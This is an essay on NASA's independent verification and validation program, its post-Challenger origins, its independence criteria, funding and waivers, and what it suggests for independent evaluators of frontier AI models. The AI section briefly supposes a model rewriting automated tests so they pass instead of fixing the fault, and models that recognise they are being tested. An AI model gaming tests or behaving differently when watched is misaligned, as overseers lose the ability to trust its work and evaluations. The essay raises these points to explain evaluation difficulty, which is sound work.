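# NASA's independent verification and validation as a model for the independence of AI evaluators

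## What is independent verification and validation, and why did NASA adopt it?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of software by an organization separate from the one that develops it. Engineers in NASA's IV&V program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, look for faults in the software of the agency's most critical missions while the developers are still writing it. NASA first hired outside checkers for the Space Shuttle in 1988, two years after it lost the orbiter Challenger. Within three years the Shuttle's managers wanted to end the outside checking, but it continued. Its history now interests people outside spaceflight because the companies that build the most capable AI models also do much of the testing themselves, and it is an open question how independent an outside evaluator can be.

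Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it does what its users and mission need, regardless of what those requirements specify. Engineers summarize verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?", a shorthand that appears in NASA's *IV&V Overview*.

The difference mattered in May 1992, when the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour tried to meet and repair an Intelsat communications satellite. One routine in the flight software worked out the engine firings for the approach by repeating a calculation until the answer settled within set limits. This time it never settled, because the software held the Shuttle's position and velocity to double precision but the limits only to single precision. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before staff worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value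 from the ground. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, was reviewing the Shuttle's software that year. Its report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), traces the problem to erroneous requirements. The routine would therefore have failed even if a programmer had followed the requirements exactly and an inspector had confirmed it.

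Not everyone distinguishes verification from validation in this way. In its report on Shuttle software, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1991), which audits federal agencies for Congress, quoted a 1983 industry standard that defined validation, too, as compliance with requirements. GAO added that the distinction mattered only to theorists. An inspector who took that definition literally could have passed the rendezvous routine for both verification and validation.

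### Why developers are poor judges of their own work

The usual argument for having outsiders check software is conflict of interest. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), developers have an inherent conflict in proving that their own software works, so the checkers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of them.

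The National Research Council committee's interim report of July 1992 gave subtler reasons, none of which assumed dishonesty. IBM wrote the Shuttle's primary flight software, Rockwell the backup, and Rocketdyne the software for the main engine controller. Each contractor had an incentive to focus on its own component, so the interfaces between components were no one's particular responsibility. The contractors' inspectors also compared two descriptions of the same thing, such as a module's requirements and its design, but generally did not ask whether the requirements were right for the underlying hardware. They paid little attention to rare conditions such as equipment failures or crew mistakes.

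The Shuttle program's culture also worried the committee. It admired the program's openness and teamwork but saw a risk in them, because people who work by consensus may keep a doubt to themselves to protect their organization or to keep things moving. Once someone proposes a solution, everyone else tends to reason from it, especially if the customer proposed it. The problem gets worse over time because experienced people move to newer projects, and IBM estimated that a replacement needed at least two years to understand the software properly.

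The committee conceded that it had found no case in which peer pressure had stifled a concern, so its argument about that risk rested on the judgment of ten experienced engineers and computer scientists. Its complaint about narrow inspections had firmer support, because the Intelsat rendezvous had just provided an example.

### From Challenger to the first outside checkers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The cause was a failed joint and seal in one of its solid rocket motors, not software. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, to investigate. One of its findings was that safety staff often answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to question. At the Kennedy Space Center,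 for example, it found that most of the safety and quality organizations reported to supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. The commission recommended a new safety office, independent of NASA's programs, whose head would report directly to the agency's Administrator.

The commission told NASA to re-examine its analyses of what could go wrong with the Shuttle, and asked the National Research Council to appoint a panel to audit the effort. That panel then questioned how NASA checked software. Later accounts often oversimplify this by crediting the commission with inventing NASA's software checkers; SpaceNews, for example, wrote that the commission had recommended an independent center for software review.

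The panel had good reason to look at the software, because five on-board computers controlled nearly every phase of a flight. Four ran the primary software in parallel, and the fifth ran the backup. Some events during a flight had to happen within milliseconds of their planned time, and an error of as little as ten milliseconds could lead to the loss of the vehicle and its crew. NASA also modified the software for every mission. According to GAO, one update used for four flights changed about 73,400 lines of code, or about 12 percent of the total.

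A separate group within IBM tested what IBM's programmers wrote. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, thought highly of the way NASA and its contractors checked the software. In an appendix to the commission's report, he described an independent verification group that took "an adversary attitude" toward the developers and tested the software as a customer would. Unexpected errors had turned up at that stage only about six times in the program's history, and each one caused real concern. Feynman saw none of the gradual decline in standards that he had found in the rocket boosters and the main engines, but he worried that managers had begun to suggest cutting back the tests.

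The audit panel was less favorable in its January 1988 report, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*. It agreed that the process was well run and that NASA should keep it, and it accepted that the software had never caused a problem in operation. But it doubted that a second group inside IBM was independent enough, even though that group did not report to the development manager. NASA staff also pointed to a laboratory at the Johnson Space Center that ran the finished software in simulation. The panel considered this a good end-to-end test but no substitute for IV&V. Johnson's safety office was short of staff and did little independent review of software. GAO later noted that the heads of IBM's development and verification divisions reported to the same supervisor.

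Feynman and the panel do not really contradict each other. Feynman described how a group of people behaved in 1986, while the panel asked what would oblige them to keep behaving that way and found little in the organizational structure that would. So NASA had no software disaster to cite when it adopted IV&V; the case rested on an accident with a different cause and on a principle about who should check whom.

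For comparison, the panel looked at aircraft. A separate organization certified military aircraft and carried out the IV&V of their software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying airliners, and it relied on engineers whom the manufacturer paid but who answered to the FAA for this part of their work. The panel was content with both arrangements, so it evidently thought that a checker paid by the developer could still be independent if they reported to somebody else. For the Shuttle, the National Research Council likewise recommended giving responsibility for approving software IV&V to entities outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed and operated the vehicle.

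After its staff had made their own study, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote to NASA on March 31, 1988, urging it "in the strongest possible terms" to set up independent checking. When NASA's Administrator replied on May 9, the agency still believed that its procedures were adequate, but it agreed to expand an existing contract with Intermetrics, a company that already did engineering work on the Shuttle's avionics and had no part in developing its software. The new work began that month with 40 people.

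### The GAO report of 1991

NASA also promised the House committee a steering group that would recommend improvements. The group met in June 1988. Members agreed that the program could benefit from more independence or oversight, and some wanted a new office that reported to NASA's safety organization and was funded outside the Shuttle program's budget. The chairman then moved to another job, and the group never held a second meeting or wrote its recommendations.

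The House committee asked GAO to find out what had happened since. In February 1991 GAO reported that NASA had made "virtually no progress". Intermetrics had sent NASA 219 recommendations, which the agency had dealt with as follows:

| What NASA did with the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Changed the software | 6 |
| Had not yet finished analyzing or reviewing it | 51 |
| Deferred it as a minor matter of documentation or maintenance | 29 |
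| Ruled it invalid, or ruled that the software needed no change | 133 |

Shuttle managers took these numbers as proof that the work added little. They told GAO that the problems Intermetrics had found were either insignificant or ones that NASA's own process would have caught. They also said they could find better uses for $4 million a year, and they planned to end the work in 1991.

I would not put much weight on the six, because a low figure could mean either that the contractor raised trivial points or that the agency did not listen. The fact that Intermetrics had not contested any of NASA's decisions is also weak support for the managers, because the Shuttle program office, whose software Intermetrics was checking, controlled its budget. GAO objected to the managers' reasoning on other grounds. It argued that independent checking exists to provide additional assurance and ideally should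 find no significant errors, so finding few was no reason to stop. That is right, but the same argument could also be used to excuse an incompetent checker.

GAO recommended that NASA require IV&V for the Shuttle and put it outside the program office's control. NASA replied that it had adopted every recommendation it considered critical to flight, that the checks built into its contractors' work were sufficient, and that it would ask the National Research Council for another opinion. That request led to the 1992 committee, and NASA followed its advice to keep the outside checkers.

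### How the program came to West Virginia

While the Shuttle office was trying to end its IV&V contract, Congress required NASA, in the appropriations act of October 1991, to give West Virginia University $10 million from the agency's construction funds to establish an IV&V facility. SpaceNews attributes the choice of Fairmont largely to Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee at the time. NASA awarded the grant to the university's research corporation in January 1992. That month, the National Research Council convened the committee whose tasks included considering whether the Shuttle should have IV&V at all.

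Under the grant, the university's corporation would own the two-story facility and pay to run it. In June 1993, a university official wrote to Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan that he was concerned about the operating costs and asked for help. In July, NASA signed the first of a series of agreements to pay those costs itself. Builders finished the facility in May 1994, at a total cost of $12 million, and it opened in June. The NASA Office of Inspector General could not establish what Byrd or Mollohan had done about the letter, but it found that NASA had no legal obligation to pay the operating costs and had paid about $82.8 million by 2013.

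NASA dates its IV&V program to 1993 and credits the National Research Council and the Rogers Commission. This fairly explains why the agency has independent checkers, but not why they have a building in Fairmont. The Research Council and GAO had asked for a separate organization but took no view on its location. The reason for the location is in the appropriations act. Congress also contributed to the safety argument, through the House committee's letter and its request to GAO.

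### What changes when the product is an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its behavior comes from training, whereas IBM's programmers wrote the Shuttle's guidance software directly. The developer's programmers write a procedure that runs the model over enormous quantities of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. Further training rewards the answers and actions the developer prefers. The developer can read all of the resulting numbers but, for most behaviors, cannot tell which ones are responsible. Nobody can check a trained model piece by piece against its requirements, as an inspector could with Shuttle code, so most of what people know about its behavior comes from observing it.

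For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a requirements document is a behavior specification, the developer's written statement of how the model should act, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. An evaluator is a person or group that assesses a model's capabilities, goals or behavior, and may be a team inside the developer, a hired firm, a nonprofit or a government institute. Evaluators do verification when they check whether a model follows its specification, and validation when they ask whether a model that followed it faithfully would serve its users and the public. Validation can expose faults in the specification itself.

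Many evaluations measure ability by giving a model a problem and recording whether the model solves it. Assessing goals is harder. Here, a model's goals are the outcomes that its behavior tends to bring about across many situations, including untested ones. The word implies nothing about what, if anything, a model experiences. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program until all of its automated tests pass. The model might fix the fault, or it might rewrite the tests so that they pass regardless. A test of ability shows whether the model can fix the fault, but an assessment of its goals has to establish which it does when it could do either, and whether it would do the same if nothing suggested that anyone was checking. Being in a simulator did not make Shuttle software behave better, but a frontier model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation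 awareness. When it does, its good conduct during the test is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

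## What do technical, managerial and financial independence require?

The National Research Council committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software in 1992 called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V. It defined independence as the checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint, and divided it into technical, managerial and financial independence. For each kind, it set conditions that an outsider could check a real organization against.

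Two later documents keep the same division. One is IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) puts its definitions in an annex labeled "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The other is NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), which the agency applies to its own projects. The three sets of definitions look almost identical, but some of the small differences would change who counts as independent.

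### Technical independence

No one who worked on the system's development may serve on the checking team. But the committee expected an effective team to include people who already knew the system or had enough related experience to learn it quickly.

The checkers must also form their own understanding of the problem, and of how the software should solve it, without influence from the developers. The committee thought this fresh viewpoint critical for finding subtle errors that the developers' own tests and reviews miss. It is also the hardest condition to confirm from outside, because no record shows whose assumptions a checker has absorbed in the way that a staff list shows whether the checker ever worked on the system. NASA's checkers build their understanding from the project's own concept studies, operations plans and requirements, and they typically work with the developers to interpret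 them. This is probably unavoidable, but it means that checkers can reach independent conclusions while still relying on the project for their information.

Finally, the checkers must use or build their own tools for testing and analysis. The committee accepted that this is often impractical for large tools such as simulators or compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run). Checkers who share such a tool with the developers should run extra tests on the tool itself, in case it hides errors in the software. For example, if a simulator models a thruster as slightly stronger than the real one, the developers could tune their software to the simulated thruster, and the software would pass the checkers' tests if they used the same simulator.

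IEEE exempted off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from testing by the checkers, who should still verify the data they put in. NASA left tools out of its definition of technical independence, so a team could rely entirely on the project's simulator and still meet it.

### Managerial independence

Responsibility for IV&V must lie outside both the contractor that writes the software and the program office that manages the work. But a separate organization can still take instructions, so the committee also required the checkers to decide four things for themselves:

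- which areas of the system to analyze and test;
- which techniques to use;
- when to do each piece of work, within the system's overall schedule;
- which technical issues to act on.

The committee added that, to be most effective, the checkers should present their findings to the developers and management at the same time. It did not explain why, but developers who hear first can persuade the checkers to weaken or drop a finding before any manager knows about it, and developers who hear last lose time they could have spent on the repair. IEEE went further and said that checkers must be free to send their results to management without the developers' prior approval or pressure from them.

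NASA weakened several of these conditions. Its standard gives the checkers the first three decisions but omits the fourth, although NASA includes it in the shorter definition on its IV&V overview page. Under the standard, the checkers report to both groups "in a timely manner", not simultaneously. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that management receive findings without the developers having to approve them, since it uses "should" for this provision and "shall" for requirements.

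NASA requires the checkers to negotiate their plan with the project they are checking, and its safety authority must also agree to the plan. The plan sets out which software the checkers will examine, by what methods and how rigorously, so negotiating it lets the project influence decisions that the 1993 definition reserves for the checkers. Negotiating need not mean giving in, since the checkers need to learn about the schedule and design from the project's engineers. The project's staff may also monitor the checkers' work, review their source data and audit their methods. That seems reasonable, since an independent team can be wrong too, provided that the project does not use the audits to wear the team down.

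### Financial independence

Financial independence requires an organization outside both the contractor and the program office to control the checkers' budget. The committee wanted to prevent anyone from diverting the money, which could keep the checkers from finishing their work, or using it to pressure them.

According to the National Research Council, the Shuttle program office had scheduled outside checking to end by October 1992 to save $3.2 million a year, when the flight software cost well over $100 million a year. Pressure is harder to document than a funding cut like this one. A team that knows the program office will decide on its next contract may drop a few arguments that it would otherwise have pursued, and this would not appear in the accounts.

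According to NASA, an IV&V team can be financially independent even if someone else controls its budget, as long as the team has enough money to complete its work and nobody uses the funding to influence it. Who can withhold the money therefore matters more than where it comes from. The agency's Mission Support Directorate funds NASA's IV&V program, but projects may also pay for services directly.

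A larger gap in the wording is that IEEE and NASA bar only the development organization from controlling the budget, whereas the committee barred both the contractor and the program office. Read literally, the later wording would have let the Shuttle program office control the checkers' budget, because the office was the customer of IBM and Rockwell, not a developer. NASA's ban on financial pressure would still apply, but it is much harder to enforce than a rule about who controls the budget.

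### The forms of IV&V

The committee described four arrangements that were in common use, which differ mainly in who the checkers report to.

In *classical* IV&V, the checkers report to a part of the customer's organization that has no direct role in developing the software. The committee's example was the Navy's Trident submarine program, in which one naval laboratory developed the software and another checked it. The committee evidently thought that independence required separate management, funding and technical work, but not separate employers.

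NASA's current rule is stricter about companies. *SWE-141*, the handbook page on NASA's IV&V requirement, excludes any checker that is part of a company associated with the developer or that has an actual or perceived conflict of interest. If the rule also covered government bodies, it would exclude an arrangement like Trident's. It would also exclude NASA's own IV&V program whenever another part of NASA wrote the software.

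*Modified* IV&V is common in large programs where one organization, the prime integrator, manages development of the whole system. The prime integrator may be the customer or a contractor. It hires one company to write the software and another to check it, and it directs and pays both. The checkers keep some independence because they work for a different company under a separate contract.

With *internal* IV&V, the company that writes the software also checks it, using a team that reports to a different level of management. The team already knows the system, which saves time and money. But it shares the developers' environment and corporate culture, so it is likely to overlook the same things they do. It also faces pressure from colleagues and from the company's need for profit.

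*Embedded* checkers report to the same management as the developers, use the same checklists and attend the same reviews. They can report their findings to the developers quickly. The committee thought that any independence these checkers had came only from their own diligence and integrity, and that they might approve a bad group decision without realizing it.

IEEE added a fifth form, *integrated* IV&V, in which the checkers have separate management and funding but work alongside the developers, reviewing unfinished work and attending inspections. The Air Force had told the committee that more distant checkers take longer to get their findings back to the developers. Integrated IV&V addresses this delay but gives up some technical independence.

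In each cell of the table below, the first word summarizes the committee's judgment and the second is the grade IEEE gave in 2004 (rigorous, conditional or minimal).

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full; rigorous | Full; rigorous | Full; rigorous |
| Modified | Partial; rigorous | Partial; conditional | None; rigorous |
| Integrated (IEEE only) | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
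| Internal | Partial; conditional | Partial; conditional | None; conditional |
| Embedded | None; minimal | None; minimal | None; minimal |

IEEE and the committee disagree most sharply about financial independence in the modified form. IEEE graded it as rigorous because the prime integrator sets aside a separate budget for the checkers. The committee objected that the same organization paid both the checkers and the developers. The committee's view is more convincing. A separate budget makes it harder to divert the checkers' money during the year, but it does little to protect them from pressure, because the prime integrator still decides the size of the next budget. IEEE also assumed that the prime integrator does some or all of the development itself, in which case the arrangement fails IEEE's own definition of financial independence.

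IEEE was also generous to internal checkers, calling their financial independence conditional even though it acknowledged that the development group controls their budget and may spend the money on its own problems.

The two bodies also disagree about technical independence in the modified form. IEEE considered it intact because the checkers have their own staff and form their own opinion. The committee considered it incomplete because the checkers take direction from the same organization as the developers. This objection is odd under the committee's own definition, which doesn't cover direction, but it makes sense in practice because a team's understanding of a system depends partly on which parts the team is asked to examine.

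The choice of form is supposed to depend on how much harm an error could do. The committee wrote that organizations typically use classical IV&V where a software error could cause loss of life or of the mission. IEEE likewise reserved it for the most critical software and considered modified IV&V appropriate for software one level less critical. NASA did not use the classical form for the Shuttle, even though a software error could kill the crew.

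### The Shuttle arrangement in 1992

Three groups outside the development teams helped check the Shuttle's flight software, but none was independent in all three ways.

IBM's checkers had some technical and managerial independence because they were a separate group with their own reporting line. This independence was limited, because they shared the programmers' corporate culture and had the same supervisor one level up. The team only checked whether IBM followed its own processes and met NASA's requirements, which is verification but not validation. IBM funded the team that checked its work. The committee classed the team as internal IV&V, and the other development contractors had similar teams.

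The committee put Intermetrics, the contractor NASA hired in 1988, in the modified category. NASA acted as the prime integrator, and Intermetrics reported to it at the same level as IBM and Rockwell. A second firm, Smith Advanced Technology, worked on the same terms.

Intermetrics had strong technical independence. In a briefing that the National Research Council printed with its report, the company said it had built its own analysis tools for tracing parameters and drawing flowcharts, and ran them on copies of the actual flight software. But according to the Council, Intermetrics also supplied the compiler for the Shuttle's on-board software, so its staff were partly checking the output of their own company's product. To their credit, they did report faults in the compiler and its libraries. Still, under a strict reading of the rule about separate people and tools, somebody else should examine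 the compiler.

Intermetrics' managerial independence differed across the four decisions. The Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, which approved or rejected every change to the flight software, controlled which functions the company could investigate. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and turned to other parts only when the program identified them as pressing. It also excluded some categories, such as payload management software, because it lacked the resources. It chose its own techniques, rating the risk of each change within its scope and then selecting one of three depths of analysis. Its timing depended largely on the board, because it had to complete a first analysis before the board reviewed a change.

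Intermetrics and the board shared the fourth decision, which was over which issues to act on. Intermetrics could file formal reports of faults it found, but the board ruled on them, and the company could not appeal to a higher authority if it disagreed.

Intermetrics had no financial independence from the program, because its budget also came from the board. The committee believed that Intermetrics would have been more effective if another organization had funded it, since it would have had more freedom to choose what to analyze and how deeply. The board had already curtailed one Intermetrics analysis to save money. The definitions treat financial and managerial independence separately, but an organization that controls the budget can make many of the managerial decisions indirectly.

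The Johnson Space Center's safety office reported directly to the center's director, not to the Shuttle program, so the committee judged it managerially independent of the program. The committee concluded that the office was not financially independent, because the Shuttle program office provided part of the money for its IV&V work. NASA's safety office at headquarters provided the rest, so the financial dependence was only partial, unlike that of Intermetrics.

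The office's managerial independence was also limited, because Johnson helped to develop and operate the Shuttle and its director therefore had an interest in the outcome too. The committee recommended moving IV&V outside both the program and the centers, so the office would not have qualified. Its good reporting line did not make up for the shortage of staff that the 1988 audit panel had found there.

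NASA did not necessarily see these arrangements as compromises. In January 1992, its headquarters safety office told the committee that IV&V meant checking by an organization that was neither developing nor acquiring the software. Apart from its compiler work, Intermetrics easily met that definition. But the definition covers only who the checkers are, and the committee's main objections were about who directed and paid them. The committee noted that the Air Force and the Navy sometimes had their IV&V contractors report to a group completely outside the program. For the Shuttle, that group could have been the headquarters safety office, and NASA could have made the change while keeping all of Intermetrics' analysts and tools.

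## How does NASA choose, fund and carry out independent checks?

NASA later made much the same change for the whole agency. According to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), the IV&V program operates within the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at NASA headquarters. That puts the checkers outside the mission directorates, the divisions that run NASA's science and human spaceflight projects. This position doesn't determine which projects they check, what they can do about a fault, or whether they have enough money for the work.

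### Which projects must have IV&V

Requirement SWE-141 in NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, lists the projects that must have independent verification and validation (IV&V). The first group is Category 1, which covers human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion, and projects that carry significant radioactive material. A robotic Mars lander with a lifetime cost of $600 million would fall into Category 1 only if it carried significant radioactive material.

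The lander falls into Category 2, which covers projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, as well as cheaper ones that NASA considers a high priority because of their importance, new technology or foreign partners. A Category 2 project needs IV&V only if its payload is in Class A or Class B, the classes in which NASA tolerates the least risk. We assume the lander is in Class B, so it needs IV&V.

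The head of a mission directorate can also add a project that fits neither group. The agency's chief of safety held this power until March 2022, when NASA issued revision D of the rules, the latest in the handbook's history of the requirement. The change moved the decision from an office with no missions of its own to the people responsible for delivering missions, who have less reason to add a cost to their own projects.

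The transfer may be less complete than the rule suggests. NASA's *SWE-223*, the handbook page on exemptions, still mentions the safety chief as someone who can require IV&V for certain projects outside the usual groups. According to its own log, NASA added AI-generated text to a series of handbook pages in September 2025, so where an explanatory passage differs from a numbered requirement, the requirement is the better guide.

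These fixed categories are newer than the program. In 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the Chief Engineer's office asked every NASA center what software it was developing, then picked the projects where failure was most likely and would do the most harm. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of senior safety specialists that reports to Congress and NASA, had already recommended a defined threshold in January 2013. An outsider can check a project's cost and class more easily than an estimate of its risk. But a cheap project with dangerous software can fall below the threshold, and then the directorate head has to notice it.

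The rules also don't apply to software work that began before they took effect, and NASA gives the International Space Station and the Hubble telescope as examples. The agency can still check such software, and the Space Station was among the projects that received IV&V in 2014.

### What the checkers examine

Work on the lander should begin by Key Decision Point A, when NASA decides whether the preliminary plans justify further funding. For projects without this milestone, work should begin no later than the system requirements review.

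The checkers rank the functions of the lander's software by how much damage a failure could do and how likely the software is to contain undiscovered faults. Software that controls the landing engines would rank high on both counts, while software that compresses photographs probably would not. The ranking determines which parts they analyze and how thoroughly. They set out these choices in the plan they negotiate with the project, along with any analyses they will do only partly or not at all, and revise the plan as they learn more about the mission.

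For each function they ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing anything it shouldn't, and whether it will respond properly when something else goes wrong, such as a sensor failing. NASA's handbook describes what they look at as development proceeds:

| Stage | What the checkers study | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Mission objectives, operations plans, feasibility studies | Can the planned system do the job, and has the project identified the hazards and security threats? |
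| Requirements | System and software requirements | Are they correct, complete, consistent and testable? |
| Design | Architecture, detailed design, interfaces | Does the design meet every requirement, and do the parts fit together? |
| Code | Source code, including reused and off-the-shelf software | Does the code match the design, and does it do anything that nobody asked for? |
| Testing | Test plans, procedures, simulations, results | Do the tests cover every requirement, in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones? |
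| Operations | Updates to software already in use | Could a change in one place cause trouble elsewhere? |

The checkers can follow a single hazard through all of these stages. The lander's engines must shut down when its legs touch the ground, but a sensor might register the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, as a landing. At the concept stage, the checkers would make sure that the project had listed early shutdown as a hazard. They would then look for a requirement to ignore the leg sensors until the lander was close to the ground, find the part of the design that met it, and read the code. Finally, they would confirm that somebody had tested the software with a false signal. The handbook lists the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, as a case in which software shut down the descent engines too early.

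The checkers attend the project's technical meetings and inspections because their findings are most useful while the developers are still working on the requirement or design in question. Changing it costs more once the project has formally approved it.

Most of this work is analysis of other people's documents, code and tests, but the program also runs its own tests. One team built a simulation for Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The simulation can complete a run without human intervention, perform aborts and return to an earlier point in the run. Its value as an independent check depends on how much the team relied on the developers' models to build it.

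### Can the checkers stop a launch?

When the checkers find a fault, they record it and report it to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. They must then track it and "ensure" that the project addresses it, although this duty doesn't give them the power to order a change. A project could presumably address a fault by fixing it or by explaining why it accepts the risk.

The handbook's list of the checkers' duties includes no scale for grading how serious an issue is and no procedure for appealing if the project disagrees. NASA does grade software by the consequences of failure, from software where a single failure could kill someone or destroy the spacecraft to software where several failures together would only lose some data or inconvenience the operator. But these grades don't show how serious a particular issue is, because critical software can also have trivial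 faults.

The checkers cannot stop a launch. At each major review, they tell the project whether they think the software meets the criteria for going ahead, and the project's management decides. Their superior, the chief of safety, can suspend any operation or project activity that presents an unacceptable risk, an authority that the heads of NASA's engineering and medical oversight offices do not have. A team that lost an argument with a project could therefore take it to the program's director, who could take it to the chief of safety.

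Intermetrics had no such route in 1992. But this route comes from the reporting line, not a written right of appeal, so it depends on the safety chief's willingness to use the power. The program also has little protection against the chief. NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency, reported that an earlier safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, once visited the program unexpectedly and immediately relieved its director of his duties.

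### Who can waive the requirement

If the lander qualifies for IV&V but NASA has no money left to pay for it, the project must either pay for the work itself or request a waiver. The request must describe the software's risks, how the project will reduce them, and why safety would not suffer without IV&V. Safety staff at the project's NASA center review the request first. The IV&V Advisory Board then makes a recommendation, and the agency's chief of safety makes the final decision. Revision D was the first to make the chief's final authority a numbered requirement.

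The safety office can veto exemptions, which matters more than the power it lost to add projects. A mission directorate can choose not to volunteer a borderline project, but it cannot exempt one that clearly qualifies without the office's agreement.

The advisory board is less independent. In 2014, its equivalent included a representative of each mission directorate, the Chief Engineer, the Chief Information Officer, the director of the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland and the director of the IV&V program. The safety chief both chaired the board and received its recommendations. These are sensible people to consult about dividing a limited budget, but they are less suitable for judging whether a mission can safely do without a check, because some of them represented the missions.

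In 2014, the Inspector General also found that NASA's guidance did not explicitly require a project that went without IV&V to record why it had accepted the risk. The auditors wanted the reasons in the project's risk database, where safety staff and later projects with similar software could find them. Their example was TDRS-K, a communications satellite that flew without IV&V and then had a software fault in orbit. NASA agreed to change the waiver process by June 2015.

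A waiver granted for lack of money is hard to defend on technical grounds. The project qualified for independent checks because its software was risky, and a shortage of funds at headquarters does not reduce that risk.

### What the 2014 audit found about spending

NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V in fiscal year 2014, but the President's request of $31.3 million would have covered only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more, including OSIRIS-REx, a mission to collect a sample from an asteroid, and the Mars lander InSight. The other four went without, among them ICESat-2, a satellite that measures the height of ice sheets.

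In fiscal 2013 the program spent $37.5 million, of which $25.2 million paid for IV&V services and $12.3 million for facility and program operations. Operations included items such as security, computers and civil servants' salaries, so it would be unfair to treat all of that spending as waste. Program officials projected that, with a flat budget of $31 million a year from 2015, operations' share would rise to 42 percent by 2018.

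The auditors concentrated on the university corporation's building in Fairmont. In July 2010, the program had also rented two floors of a private office building next door. The auditors compared the two:

| | University corporation's building | Private building |
|---|---|---|
| Space the program used (square feet) | 20,297 | 27,293 |
| Program staff based there, 2014 | about 47 | about 144 |
| Cost, fiscal 2013 | $3.41 million | $556,128 |

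That works out at about $168 per square foot in the first building and $20 in the second. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because NASA was paying to run the whole first building, including space that other tenants used, and some of the services it bought there supported both buildings. Even so, the auditors found odd expenses. NASA paid $993,000 in 2010 to replace the roof of a building it did not own, including $145,000 for a roofing consultant. The corporation also added 26 percent for overhead to many of its purchases, so $10,930 of ham for a students' day in the park cost NASA $13,772.

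The Inspector General estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million between 2015 and 2018 by moving its civil servants to Goddard, or $8.1 million by moving them next door. The additional $7.8 million from Congress had paid for four projects, at about $2 million each. The savings from leaving the building would therefore have covered one or two more projects in most years. That would have helped, but it would not have closed a gap of four projects, or the gap of eight that the President's request would have left.

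NASA agreed to study the alternatives by the end of 2014. It had already tried to negotiate lower costs, but the university had shown no interest. A university official told the auditors that the building cost the university nothing and brought it no benefit. The program stayed, and *NASA Taps WVU Research Corp for Katherine Johnson Facility Maintenance* (Martin, 2019) reported a new contract with the same corporation, worth up to $24.9 million over as much as five years. The previous contract had been worth $40 million over five years, so NASA may have obtained a better price, or the new contract may have covered less.

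### When a project pays for its own checks

NASA's safety office and mission directorates both fund the program. The directorates' money is less independent because they want their missions to launch on time and within budget, though it is still at least one level removed from any particular project.

When a project pays for its own IV&V, the checkers are no longer financially independent of it. NASA's handbook gives conflicting accounts of who pays for a project's IV&V. According to its page on exemptions, the funding comes from outside the project's budget to keep the checkers impartial. But according to its page on SWE-141, unfunded projects must pay for the work themselves.

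NASA's policy also makes Fairmont the sole provider of IV&V unless the agency approves another, so a project cannot choose a more lenient checker, and it cannot cancel the work without a waiver from the chief of safety. But a project can still press for less work, and has a reason to when it is short of money. To prevent that, the safety authority would have to notice what the narrower plan left out.

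### The budget and staff in 2026

In its fiscal 2026 request, the White House proposed cutting the program heavily, to $9.9 million, enough to support NASA's future Moon and Mars programs. Congress had given the program $39.1 million in 2014, although the two figures may not include the same contributions from the directorates. The proposed budget would have left little for science missions similar to the imaginary lander, regardless of what SWE-141 required.

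The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the reduction in *Senate Report 119-44*, citing the expected growth in human spaceflight, but did not specify an amount for the program. Congress then gave $3.0 billion for 2026 to the larger account that funds the safety office, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. This was close to the 2025 level and far above the $2.1 billion the White House had requested. IV&V's share was still unclear more than six months into the fiscal year. As of April 20, NASA had not released its 2026 spending plan, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

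The White House then proposed cutting the same account by a third for 2027. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reported that House appropriators rejected deep cuts to NASA as a whole. Congress has so far protected the checkers more reliably than the executive branch has, as it did in 1988 and 2014. No single project can take away the program's budget, but the administration can propose to remove most of it, so the program's financial independence depends on each year's politics.

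NASA has begun moving some of the program's work from contractors to civil servants. In May 2014, the program had 273 people, of whom 224 were contractors, 44 were civil servants and five worked for the university. On May 5, 2026, Goddard's acting director told staff in a memo that NASA would begin bringing critical work at Fairmont into the civil service (NASA Watch, *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*, 2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, had ordered the change across the agency. By August, the program had hired 51 new civil servants, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). At least some of them had already worked there as contractors.

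The hiring followed staff losses elsewhere in NASA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 25 of 36 NASA projects had reported effects from reduced staffing. The Fairmont facility was therefore adding permanent staff while many of the teams whose software it might check were short of people.

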